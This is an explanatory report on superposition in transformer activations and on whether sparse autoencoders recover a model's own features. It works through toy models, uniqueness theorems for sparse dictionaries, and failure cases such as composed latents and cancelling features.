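# Superposition in transformer activations: do sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses?

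## Superposition, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists over many layers, and then predicts the next word or word fragment. People who want to know why a model gave a certain answer would like to read these lists, for example to find where the model represents that a sentence is in French or concerns a lawsuit. Reading the numbers one at a time mostly fails, because a single number tends to go up for several unrelated things. The best-known explanation, called superposition, is that a neural network stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across many of the numbers and letting the patterns overlap. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate these patterns. People still disagree about whether the resulting patterns are the ones the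 model itself uses, partly because they mean different things by that phrase.

### Activations and neurons

The language models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An attention block adds information from other tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The vector a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular with interpretability researchers, a residual-stream activation has 512 numbers.

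The MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the simplest models the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's outputs form a vector, and each number in that vector is the output of one neuron.

There is more reason to expect meaning in a neuron than in a coordinate of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which gave the superposition account its present form, explains why. Rotating the residual stream by an arbitrary amount and adjusting the weights around it to compensate changes the numbers in the vector but not the model's behaviour, so there is no reason for any single number to stand for a concept. Rotating the neuron activations in an MLP block in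 the same way would change the model's behaviour, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. There is therefore at least some pressure during training to line concepts up with neurons.

Some neurons do correspond to a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at one particular orientation. They supported this interpretation with seven arguments, including tests on synthetic images and a hand-written replacement for the neurons' weights. But the same network has a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images they generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*,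 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic. This also makes the weights hard to interpret because, as Olah and colleagues observe, one connection between two neurons with five meanings each is really 25 connections.

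### More directions than dimensions

The superposition account rests on two claims, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that features are directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers of an activation. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. In its general form the claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as follows: for an input x with properties ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on, the activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions,

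h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d.

Each ρ measures how strongly a property is present, and the matching w is the direction that represents that property in the activation. The properties can be arbitrarily complicated ("is a clause describing music" is no simple function of the letters), but the step from properties to activation has to be a sum. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this format. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated format would take several layers to extract. This argument shows only that directions are convenient, and some concepts may occupy planes or curves instead.

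The second claim is that there are more features than dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular. If the features' directions are all perpendicular, a later layer can measure each feature with a dot product (multiplying matching numbers and adding the results) without picking up any of the others. With more than n features, some directions must overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of another, which is called interference.

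The second claim is believable because overlaps can be very small when n is large. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of n small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√n, which falls from 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.016 in 4,096. Large overlaps also become exponentially rarer as n grows. The chance that two random directions have a dot product beyond some tolerance ε, positive or negative, is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). In 4,096 dimensions with a tolerance of 0.1, one can draw about 28,000 random directions before expecting a single pair to exceed it. With a tolerance of 0.2, the number is about 6 × 10¹⁷. Olah and colleagues note in a footnote that an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular vectors but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones.

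Having room for many feature directions does not guarantee that each feature can be read accurately, because an activation is a sum and the overlaps between active features add up. If fifty other features are active and each overlaps the one of interest by 0.1, the interference can in the worst case be five times the size of the signal. The account therefore also assumes that features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs and only a few are active at once. This is plausible for language, where most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, to use an example from Elhage and colleagues.

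### From word senses to a toy model

The idea that one vector can hold several meanings as a sum is older than the transformer. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, the fixed vectors (one per word) that algorithms such as word2vec compute from which words occur near each other. The word "tie" has one vector, but it can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Under a simple statistical model of how text is generated, Arora and colleagues proved that the vector for such a word is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have if every occurrence were labelled by hand with its sense. Each sense is weighted by its share of the word's occurrences, so if "tie" means a garment in three-quarters of its occurrences in a corpus, that sense gets a weight of 0.75.

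The vector for "tie" can be split into three parts in infinitely many ways, even if the weights are known, so knowing that it is a sum is not enough to identify the parts. Arora and colleagues addressed this by treating all words together, since the garment sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". They used sparse coding, a method from neuroscience, to search for about 2,000 directions, far fewer than there are words, such that every word vector lies close to a sum of just a few of them. Each direction they found, which they called an atom of discourse, had a cluster of related words nearby, and the atoms in a word's sum approximately matched its senses. The choice among the infinitely many splits depends entirely on the assumption that each sum contains only a few atoms.

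Olah and colleagues applied the word "superposition" to the weights of a trained network. In a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, they found a pure car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, because the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already isolated cars before mixing them with dogs, Olah and colleagues interpreted the mixing as a way to save neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. This interpretation was based on one circuit, with no independent check on what the network's features were.

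Elhage and colleagues supplied the check by building networks so small that the features were known in advance. Their toy model takes n features as input. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze all n into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild the originals:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

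Column i of the matrix W is the direction the network gives to feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets, or biases. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance value that the experimenter sets.

Without the ReLU, superposition has no advantage. The loss rewards the network for each feature it represents and penalizes each pair of features that overlap, so the best solution gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the others. When the ReLU is present, some overlaps are harmless. If one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another's, the false reading on the other feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU also remove the false readings from small positive overlaps.

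These savings are reliable only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active together. Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

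Shi and colleagues give the arithmetic for the smallest case, two features in one dimension, which shows why sparsity has this effect. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, present independently with probability p, and let the single stored number be the first minus the second. A positive number then means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². Its total expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other. At p = 0.05 these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and sharing the dimension gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. The readout must also be non-linear here, because a purely linear one recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

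### The pentagon

The case of five features in two dimensions can also be worked by hand, and it shows a worse kind of failure than a lost signal. When Elhage and colleagues gave all five features equal importance and made each active 5% of the time, the trained directions formed a regular pentagon. We number the directions 1 to 5 around the circle and give each length 1. Neighbours are then 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.309, and directions two steps apart are at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.809. To read feature i from an activation h, we take the dot product of h with direction i, add a bias of −0.309, and apply the ReLU. The bias exactly cancels the spill-over from one neighbour.

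| What is present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 at strength 0.618 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the readout is positive for feature 1 and zero for the other four. Its value for feature 1 is too low, at 0.691 instead of 1, and the trained networks compensate by using directions slightly longer than 1. The readout is also correct when two neighbouring features are present together, because each one's spill-over happens to offset the other's bias.

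The readout fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. Each lowers the other's reading by 0.809, which takes both below the threshold, while feature 2, which lies between them, gains 0.309 from each. The readout therefore marks feature 2 as present when it is absent, and misses features 1 and 3.

Directions 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along direction 2, so the activation is identical to the one that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.618, as the last row of the table shows. No readout could tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. Someone could at best reason that one active feature is likelier than two, and would be wrong in this case. Rearranging the directions would not reduce their total squared overlap, which Shi and colleagues compute at 7.5 for the pentagon, the minimum for any five directions of length 1 in a plane.

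The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active independently on 5% of inputs, two or more are active on about 2.3% of inputs, and a pair of non-neighbours, the harmful kind, is active on about 1.1%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs and the pentagon is useless. At the 5% rate, a network that accepts an error on 1% of inputs gets two and a half features per neuron, by the method of counting in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025).

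These results show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. But Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the tidy polygons were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Polysemantic neurons, which started the discussion, don't establish that real networks use superposition, because they have other possible causes. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap.

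Bricken and colleagues found a second route to polysemantic neurons while trying to train models without superposition. A single neuron that can only be on or off might have to represent four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. Bereska and colleagues add that regularisation and noise during training can also cause polysemanticity. Whether language models really hold more features than dimensions is thus an empirical question, and later work has challenged some of the early evidence that they do.

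### Sparse autoencoders

If the account does hold for a language model, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and finding that set is the problem of Arora and colleagues over again, with activations in place of word vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap way of attacking it. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x with n numbers and produces a much longer list z with D numbers, most of them zero:

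z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of D fixed directions:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D·d_D.

Each entry of z is the value of one latent, and the full set of directions d₁ to d_D is the dictionary. The matrix W_enc, the biases b_enc and b_dec and the directions are all numbers that training adjusts, in order to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a sparsity penalty on z).

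The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as more latents are active or as they are more strongly active, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to use fewer latents. Without the penalty, the result would be useless, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rebuild x perfectly. The first SAEs on language models used the sum of the latent values as the penalty, and researchers have since tried many replacements. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise an SAE could lower the sum without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every direction to match.

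The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses many known features into a few numbers. An SAE does the reverse, expanding the few numbers into many features without being given the features in advance. Stronger sparse coding algorithms search for the best short sum separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several, but chose the simple encoder because it can handle billions of activations and because they worried that an iterative solver might recover features the model itself cannot extract. The encoder is a single matrix followed by a ReLU, which is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract any feature that the encoder can.

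Two groups applied SAEs to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and focused mainly on the dictionary with 4,096. OpenAI has since trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic has trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million ever fire. The experimenters chose these dictionary sizes, so they don't measure how many features the models contain.

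Cunningham and colleagues supposed that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, and wanted a dictionary in which each g has a close match. But no g appears in the loss. Training rewards an SAE only for short, accurate sums, so it takes a further argument or test to show that the dictionary matches the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They didn't commit to an answer, but thought the appearance of similar latents in different models supported the first view.

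### What "the model's real concept" can mean

Researchers have no settled definition of what an SAE is supposed to find. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "A property that people understand" is too narrow, because a protein-folding network like AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They used the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. People arguing about SAEs use the phrase "the model's real concept" in similarly varied ways.

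"Feature" can mean a canonical unit, which is a member of a set that is unique (there is only one such set to find), complete (it accounts for everything in the activations) and atomic (no member breaks down into simpler ones). Cunningham and colleagues intend their vectors g to be units of this sort. This is the most demanding sense of the word, and such units may not exist, because a model could compute without there being one privileged way to divide up its activations.

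"Feature" can also mean a direction that people can describe. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4 describe a latent from passages on which it fires, then use the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other text. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents of one dictionary, the scores ran from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring latent was described as responding to the number 5, and more weakly to personal names and some nouns, which doesn't sound like one concept. A good score shows that the description helps predict when the latent fires, but not that the latent represents a single concept.

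It can also mean a variable that later layers take as input and that the output depends on. Under this definition, the set of variables need not be unique, and nobody has to be able to put them into words. Testing for such a variable requires intervening on the running model. The intervention must be careful, because a hard enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model never uses that direction on its own.

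Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish identifying a feature's direction from showing that the network uses it. Their six-level scale for grading claims about features does not include human description.

People may be able to describe a latent that the model uses without knowing whether it matches a single concept in the model. One latent from Cunningham and colleagues fires almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as one would expect if it helps to complete "let's" or a possessive. So people can describe it, and there is decent evidence that the model uses it. But it does not fire on all apostrophes. The same dictionary has another latent for the apostrophe in words like "they'll" and a third for "don't" and "won't". Neither the description nor the removal can show whether the model has one apostrophe concept,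 three, or a few dozen that a larger dictionary would separate.

A latent can also fail by being easy to describe but playing no part in the model's computation. Shi and colleagues point out that a simple linear readout can extract many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. Such networks have not learned to do anything with those properties. A latent can also fail by being a variable that the model depends on heavily but that neither people nor GPT-4 have a word for.

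## When mathematics guarantees a unique sparse decomposition

Mathematical proofs are relevant mainly to the strictest meaning of "feature", the canonical unit. If a model builds every activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions, it may be possible to recover those directions from the activations alone, or several quite different dictionaries may fit equally well. The outcome depends on how many features are active at once, how close together their directions lie, and how freely the features combine.

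### A known dictionary

If the M feature directions form the columns of a matrix A, the sum becomes x = Az. Here x is an activation with n numbers, and z, the code, lists how strongly each feature is present. When M is larger than n, some non-zero vectors v satisfy Av = 0. Adding any multiple of such a v to z leaves x unchanged, so every activation has infinitely many codes.

A model might represent three features in a plane, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) is the third direction at strength 1, but it is also 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, or any weighted average of these two decompositions. If only one feature may be active, the third direction is the only solution. If two may be active, an activation can still have more than one decomposition. For example, (1, 1) is the first direction plus the second, and it is also 0.25 of the first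 plus 1.25 of the third.

If two codes with at most K active features give the same activation, their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and A sends it to zero. The code is therefore unique as long as every set of 2K columns of A is linearly independent. Conversely, as Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, if some set of at most 2K columns is linearly dependent, moving half the terms of the dependency to the other side of the equation gives two sparse codes for one activation. The pentagon has such a dependency for K = 2, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times direction 2.

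Independence is enough only if the activations are exact. When a few columns are almost dependent, a tiny error in the activation can change the code completely. Candès and Tao therefore measure how much A distorts the lengths of sparse lists. Their restricted isometry constant δ_S is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_S)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Av‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖v‖²

holds for every v with at most S non-zero entries. If δ_2K is below 1, no two K-sparse codes share an activation, and the smaller it is, the less noise can disturb the code.

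Knowing that the code is unique does not help much in finding it. There are about 10¹⁴⁶ ways to choose 50 active features out of 16,384, too many to try. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies this problem, provides a faster method, which is to choose the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, among all codes that rebuild x exactly. Standard solvers can do this efficiently. *Sparse Recovery by Non-convex Optimization* (2008) reports that Candès proved this method finds the sparse code whenever δ_2K is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. This makes the sum of latent values a natural penalty for an SAE. But the proof assumes that A is fixed, whereas an SAE can also lower the L1 norm by changing the dictionary.

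### An unknown dictionary

When the dictionary is also unknown, some ambiguity is harmless. One can always reorder the columns, or double a column and halve its strengths. Fixing each column's length at 1 rules out such rescaling. The dictionary's size must also be limited, since otherwise it could contain one column for every activation in the training data.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that, with such a limit, the decomposition is typically unique. For example, if two features are active at a time, all activations with features i and j active lie in the plane that their directions span. Each pair of features that occurs together gives one plane, and all the planes involving feature i meet in a line along that feature's direction.

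A rival dictionary must reproduce these planes. Suppose it has six directions and each activation can use two of them, which gives 15 possible pairs. If the data contain 16 activations from one plane, no two of them parallel, then at least two of the activations must use the same pair, and that pair spans the plane. A dictionary that reproduces all the planes also reproduces the lines where they meet.

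The argument still works if some combinations of features never occur, but the combinations that include a given feature must have no other feature in common, which Garfinkle and Hillar call the singleton intersection property. The strengths must also vary enough to fill each plane, and the columns in any two occurring combinations must be linearly independent. With noisy data, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise.

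This counting argument requires a lot of data. For six features with two active, 96 activations are enough. For 16,384 features with 50 active, the same formula gives about 10¹⁵², while researchers train SAEs on billions of activations. Fewer activations may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also gives no efficient way to find the dictionary, so it cannot show that training an SAE will succeed.

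### The atomic theory

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compare dictionaries of different sizes and sparsities. They start by postulating a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation equals Az exactly. The M columns of A have length 1, and z has no negative entries and at most K non-zero entries. A must also satisfy one half of the restricted isometry condition: for some fixed γ above zero, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. They call the features in this postulate atomic.

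Their first theorem also assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. More precisely, for any K atoms, the codes of the inputs on which no other atoms are active must not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, these subspaces are lines.

Theorem 1 concerns rival dictionaries that also rebuild every activation exactly and keep their own sparse codes apart in the same way. Under richness:

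- No rival of any size can manage with fewer than K active directions.
- A rival with M directions and at most K active is the original dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

If a model had 1,000 atoms with at most 20 active, for example, an exact dictionary of 999 directions would sometimes need 40.

The proof for smaller rivals is a counting argument. Each atom is a sum of some of the rival's directions. If the rival never used more than 2K − 1 directions at once, any K atoms together would involve at most 2K − 1 directions. Any group of up to 2K atoms would involve at least as many directions as atoms, because the atoms are independent. Peng and colleagues show that one could then pair each atom with a different direction, so the rival would have at least M directions and would not be smaller.

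Real SAEs may have fewer latents than the model has features, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m), the tail mass, be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most frequent. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent's direction is close to the atom's direction, and that the latent's value, compared with a threshold, shows accurately when the atom is active. Larger dictionaries have a smaller tail, so the guarantee extends to more atoms, starting with the most frequent.

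The theorem assumes that exactly K atoms are active on each input, that no atom's presence guarantees another's, and that the atoms' strengths cover the whole range from 0 to 1. It also requires the dictionary to use the correct K and to have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Peng and colleagues assume that SAE training achieves this.

Even then the guarantee is weak. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i². The tail mass beyond m then falls as 1/m, and if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee only that a dictionary of 10,000 latents contains the 100 most frequent atoms. The actual C is far larger because it grows steeply with K. With the values in the published proof, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, the setting Peng and colleagues use for their smaller SAEs. No frequency can exceed 1, so the condition then holds only when the tail mass is practically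 zero. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and they recovered a much larger share of atoms in simulations. The theorem gives a reason to expect SAEs to recover frequent atoms first, but it provides no usable guarantee for an SAE of realistic size.

Theorem 2 excludes hierarchies, because a child atom such as "dog" never occurs without its parent, "pet". Theorem 3 covers a simple kind of hierarchy, in which each family has one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, its parent and exactly one child are active, and each child has a reasonable chance of being the active one. A dictionary of m latents recovers all three atoms of a family if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the tail mass beyond the m/3 most frequent families.

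Here recovery means only that the latents fire on the right inputs. The directions are not unique, because for any t ≥ 0,

z_p·a_p + z_c·a_c = (z_p + t·z_c)·a_p + z_c·(a_c − t·a_p),

where p is the parent and c the child. Both sides describe the same activation, with parent and child active on the same inputs, but the child has a different direction on each side. A latent could therefore fire on exactly the right inputs for "dog" while its direction stood for "dog minus some pet".

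If a dictionary has room for only two latents in this family, the best two are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which leaves no latent that fires for pets in general. Peng and colleagues offer this as an explanation of feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent. If they are right, the general latent should return in a still larger SAE, as long as enough latents can be active at once.

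None of the three theorems shows that language models have atoms. Peng and colleagues checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, so any doubt is about the assumptions. The richness assumption is hard to believe for language. A token cannot be both "the" and "cat", so a model that represents the current token has pairs of features that never occur together. Peng and colleagues concede that Theorem 1 could be used to argue against the postulate, since SAEs trained with different random seeds or sizes learn different latents. They respond with the recovery principle, and they tested its predictions on two text-embedding models.

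### Blue squares

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example that seems to contradict Theorem 1. A network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. It can also have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time.

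Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that a feature always has strength 1 when present. The activation for a blue square is the sum of two directions, so its length is √2. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two latents at value 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. In the nine-latent dictionary, the "blue square" direction is the same sum scaled to length 1, so its latent has the value √2 and the L1 penalty is about 1.414. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the composed latents. Penalising the number of active latents would also favour them, because the nine-latent dictionary uses one latent where the six-latent dictionary uses two.

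This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the codes are not rich. The code for a blue square always has blue and square at equal strength, so the codes for that pair all lie on one line. The activations alone also give no reason to call the six features the true ones. A network whose real features were the nine combinations could produce the same activations, and the difference would show only in how later layers used those activations.

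When the two strengths vary independently, the blue can be strong while the square is faint, so the blue-square activations fill part of a plane. No finite set of directions, used one at a time, can reconstruct them all. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the composed latents leave an average squared error of 1/12, which is an eighth of the activations' average squared length.

Varying the strengths satisfies the weaker conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar, although the codes are still not fully rich because red and blue never occur together. Blue occurs with all three shapes, and the three corresponding planes share only the blue line. The same is true of every other colour and shape. The six original directions are therefore the only six that can rebuild the activations exactly with two active at a time. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues also applies, because a dictionary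 of six latents has no tail mass. The example of Leask and colleagues is consistent with the uniqueness theorems because it requires the strengths to move together, whereas the theorems require them to vary separately.

Uniqueness is harder to guarantee when the dictionary has more latents than there are directions to recover. Garfinkle and Hillar's formula guarantees that a seven-latent dictionary contains at least four of the six directions and that an eight-latent dictionary contains at least two. For nine latents, it guarantees none. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty also gives up some accuracy to reduce that penalty, and λ sets the rate of this trade-off. The table shows the effect in this example. In the last two rows, each latent takes the value that minimises the total loss.

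| | Six separate latents | Nine composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both strengths 1: L1 cost | 2 | 1.414 |
| Both strengths 1: squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Independent strengths: average L1 cost of the best reconstruction | 1 | 0.707 |
| Independent strengths: average squared error of the best reconstruction | 0 | 0.083 |
| Independent strengths: average total loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.152 |
| Independent strengths: average total loss at λ = 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.375 |

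The separate latents have the lower loss under the lighter penalty, but the composed latents have the lower loss under the heavier one, even though only the separate latents rebuild the data exactly. So an SAE with a strong enough penalty can learn a "blue square" latent even from data that determine the six directions. Leask and colleagues found signs of composed latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2.

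### Features that cancel out

The uniqueness theorems assume that A maps different sparse codes to different activations. The opposite pairs and polygons in the toy models often violate this assumption. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed these arrangements in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, using an SAE with one matrix for both encoder and decoder, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They derive a solution in which the latents point along the true feature directions, but the latents' values can still be badly wrong.

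In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation is then (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it shrinks the strongest feature to a fifth of its value and misses the third. In another, three features in a plane point 120 degrees apart with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

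As with the pentagon, a better SAE would not solve this. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions give the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0. In the second example, subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths does not change the activation.

Cancellation cannot happen if only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the features exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, and that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features. Both results assume that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. An n-dimensional space can contain at most 2n such directions, so the results cover at most two features per dimension and exclude the pentagon.

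Uniqueness also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Suppose four features point north, south, east and west in a plane. Four latents along the diagonals can reconstruct each feature perfectly, using two latents at a time, so a plain ReLU SAE with no sparsity penalty reaches the same loss with the diagonals as with the true directions. Allowing only one active latent at a time would rule out the diagonal solution.

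Cui and colleagues propose a weighted SAE as a remedy. They observe that the usual loss measures error in the activation, not in the features. In the first example, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly even though two of the three strengths are wrong. The weighted SAE gives less weight to errors in coordinates that mix many features, and they report that its latents are more monosemantic and easier to interpret. The weights can affect which latents the SAE learns, but they cannot recover strengths that have cancelled.

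### What a one-layer encoder can read

Even with a perfect dictionary and no cancellation, an SAE may compute the wrong code, because it uses one fixed encoder for all activations instead of searching for each activation's code separately. Statisticians call this shortcut amortised inference and the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one matrix and a simple non-linear function must leave a gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active. This is true even where compressed sensing guarantees a unique code.

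To recover feature 1 exactly, its latent must output that feature's strength whatever else is active, so its encoder direction must be perpendicular to the direction of every other feature that can occur with feature 1. When there are more features than dimensions, those other directions usually span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The ReLU does not help, because it leaves positive values unchanged. The coloured shapes avoid this problem only because their six directions are perpendicular to one another.

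Researchers can narrow the gap by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search, or by giving the encoder a hidden layer. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

The accuracy a simple encoder loses depends on how many features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares two requirements for a model with M features, of which K are active at once. If the features only have to be recoverable by some method, a number of dimensions proportional to K·log(M/K) is enough. If a single dot product has to read each feature with an error below ε, the model needs on the order of (K²/log K)·log(M/K) dimensions, and K²·log M is enough. Adding a bias and an activation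 function to the readout hardly changes these bounds. Under both requirements, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is consistent with the superposition account. But doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed under the first requirement and roughly quadruples them under the second.

Meeting the second requirement can take many dimensions. Garg and colleagues use random directions to prove that on the order of K²·log M dimensions are enough. For a million features and an error below 0.5, their formula gives about 3,500 dimensions if four features are active and about 550,000 if fifty are. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions is therefore large enough for four active features. These figures cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift the reading in the same direction. With random directions in 4,096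 dimensions, the interference from 49 other features of strength 1 is typically only about 0.11. A one-layer encoder can therefore make large errors on a few inputs even if it is nearly right on most.

Garg and colleagues also show that a feature can have two different directions, one that the model adds to the activation and one that a readout uses to measure the feature. The readout direction for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the directions the model adds for other features, but it need not be close to the direction the model adds for "cat". The two "cat" directions can even be almost perpendicular to each other, although they must coincide if both have length close to 1 and the error is small. An SAE's encoder and decoder can therefore have different directions for the same latent without either being wrong.

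The amortisation gap may also matter less for interpretability than for compression. If a search finds a feature that no single dot product can read, the model's next layer may be unable to use that feature in one step. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because of this concern.

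## Experiments with known features

The uniqueness theorems don't show whether SAE training finds the right dictionary. Researchers can test this on artificial activations. They choose a set of directions to serve as features, generate each activation as a sparse sum of those directions, train an SAE on the activations alone, and check how many of the directions it found.

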